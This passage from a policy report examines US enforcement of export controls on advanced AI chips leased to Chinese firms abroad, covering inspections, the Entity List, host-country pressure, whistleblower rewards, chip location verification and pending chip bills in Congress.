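BIS agents abroad need the host government's cooperation. They had it in Singapore, but the check at Megaspeed still took place at least five months after the investigation began. Inspectors also see only what is in the building that day. An operator with advance notice can bring in servers from another site or, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, display dummies. Inspectors can detect dummies by switching the machines on and checking each chip's identity, but this takes longer than counting servers.

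Inspectors can learn very little about who is renting the chips by visiting the server room, because a rack of B200s looks the same whether a Malaysian bank or ByteDance has rented it. They need the contracts and access logs, but if the operator deals with a shell company, the true customer's name may not appear in either.

The Justice and Commerce departments point to a growing number of cases. In their joint statement, they counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and said BIS's monetary penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden years. This is progress, but the number of cases is small beside the hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI think smugglers have taken to China. A few very large cases, such as the one against Liaw and Chang, could account for a substantial share of those chips.

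Staffing may become a bigger problem in early 2027. BIS already had too few people to track the world's data centres, as Goodrich argued when the AI Diffusion Rule came out. It will also receive licence applications for existing leases by the 17 February deadline, and each application may require officials to investigate an operator and its customers. The applications will give BIS new information, at least about operators that comply.

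### The 2026 review of offshore access

Before the November rule, BIS's enforcement staff had begun to map how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that they were compiling two lists, one of countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office because such remote use was generally legal.

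The review followed Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, which scored almost as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. BIS's enforcement staff started their review a few days later.

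Such a map helps BIS decide where to send inspectors and which countries to add to the licence requirement, as it did with five in November. But a list of countries does not identify tenants, so BIS would still have to investigate individual operators. Some of the largest known leases are also for clusters in Japan and Norway, where the new destination requirement does not apply. Operators rarely name their Chinese clients, so a review of public information will miss many of them.

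The Next Web also reported doubts about whether BIS had the power to police cloud contracts, since its authority is based on the movement of goods. In November, BIS responded by treating a large Chinese lease as a change in the end use of the chips. An operator could challenge this reading in an enforcement case, which gives BIS a reason to begin with cases where the evidence of concealment is strong.

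### Limits of the Entity List

A listed company has more difficulty buying chips, spare parts and software updates but keeps the chips it already has, so Megaspeed could continue running its chips for some time. To continue large leases to Chinese customers after 17 February, it will need a licence, like any other operator. BIS reviews most of those applications case by case, but would probably apply the presumption of denial to a listed company.

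The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to name each company it wants to restrict. In September 2025 it tried to change this with *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, a rule under which any company at least 50% owned by listed companies would automatically face the same restrictions. BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of the truce over rare earths, and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

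Because of the suspension, it mattered that BIS listed Megaspeed's parent and subsidiaries separately. If Swiftdata set up a new subsidiary in the Philippines, the listing would not automatically cover it. A seller would have to treat Swiftdata's ownership as a warning sign, but could do so only if it knew about it. Under the 50% rule, BIS would not need to list the new company, but sellers would still have to trace its owner. Owners could also evade the rule by selling shares to a friendly third party until the listed companies held less than half.

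### Pressure on host countries

Malaysia acted within a day of the listing. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the trade ministry had the investment agency advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the Entity List, which mainly restricts the supply of items, but it is only advice and covers only companies that BIS has already named.

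Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around American controls, and that its investigation was continuing. Both governments could lose a good deal from the import restrictions and other penalties that BIS has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion. Unlike BIS, they can demand records from local companies, search their premises and question their directors.

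The threat is less useful when the host government does not know about the tenant either. BIS would have to decide whether a country was tolerating evasion or had failed to detect it, and the United States has itself often failed to detect smuggling. A penalty would also hurt many businesses with no connection to data centres. Officials in Malaysia might report fewer violations if they thought a report would lead to penalties on the whole country. BIS could reduce this risk by making clear that it will not punish governments for investigating violations and sharing what they find.

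### Whistleblower rewards

Someone inside the business usually knows who is using a cluster. A data-centre engineer sees who asks for technical help, an accountant sees who pays, and a broker may have arranged the deal. In the case against Liaw, prosecutors rely partly on private messages between participants, which no outside auditor would have seen. A reward gives insiders a reason to come forward before investigators find such messages.

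The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that resulted from their information. On a $140 million penalty, like the one Carlson describes for an exporter of chip-design software, the reward would be $14 million to $42 million, which is more than many years of salary. The violator would in effect pay the reward, but BIS would need staff to sort useful tips from false ones.

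Whistleblower rewards that depend on fines work badly if the violator has no assets the US government can seize, as may be true of a shell company or a fugitive. Workers in China or Southeast Asia who report violations may also risk dismissal, a lawsuit or arrest, and American law can do little to protect them. Even so, whistleblowers are probably the best way to find hidden customers at operators that falsify their records, because most other methods depend on documents the operator provides.

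### How location verification works

Location verification tests whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. A secure server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Because the signal has to go there and back, the greatest possible distance is:

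distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds over optical fibre, it must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds, or 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

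The secret key prevents another machine from responding in place of the missing chip, provided nobody can copy the key. A dummy server would fail the test because it has no key. This would make location verification much cheaper than sending inspectors to count chips, and BIS could repeat it every day.

The method has its own weaknesses. A slow network can make an honest operator's chips seem farther away than they are, so BIS would need servers near the main data-centre regions. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and BIS would then know that the chip had disappeared but not where it went. Chips already in use may not have suitable keys. Chip makers would have to pay to design and secure the system, and operators would have to keep it running.

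Location verification cannot detect remote access because it measures the connection between the chip and the test server. INF Tech's chips would pass the test because they really are in Jakarta, and the result would be identical if an Indonesian university were using them. ByteDance's cluster in Norway would pass for the same reason.

Recording the IP addresses of people who use the chips would not reliably identify restricted customers. A Chinese customer can connect through a computer in Singapore, and a user in Beijing may work for an unrestricted foreign company. The headquarters test depends on who ultimately owns the customer, which cannot be determined from any signal the chip sends.

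The method could still help BIS enforce the threshold for leases. If it shows that an operator has only 700 H100s at a site, that site alone cannot give a tenant more than 12 million TPP. If it shows 20,000, BIS knows which operator's contracts to examine.

### Chip bills in the defence bill

Tim Scott had agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. In early December 2026 Congress still had to pass the combined bill, and negotiators could change the text of all three.

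The Chip Security Act is the bill most relevant to enforcement. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips before they are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. Companies with export licences would have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

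The requirement would apply both to chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia and to those for a Malaysian company. It would help BIS notice if either company sent its chips to China, but would not reveal the subsidiary's parent or the Malaysian company's tenants. The duty to report a "different user" would cover a hidden tenant only if BIS treated someone who only rents the chip as its user. The same question has made older leases hard to classify.

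The version of the AI Overwatch Act that Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025 would require BIS to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and other countries of concern. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. The president can veto such a resolution, so blocking a sale that the president supported would normally take two-thirds of both houses. The procedure would not cover a lease of chips already in Malaysia, because the operator is not exporting anything to China.

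The MATCH Act, which concerns an earlier stage of the supply chain, would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on equipment for Chinese chip factories. This could affect renting indirectly, since Chinese companies that cannot get enough chips at home have more reason to look for them abroad. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three bills.
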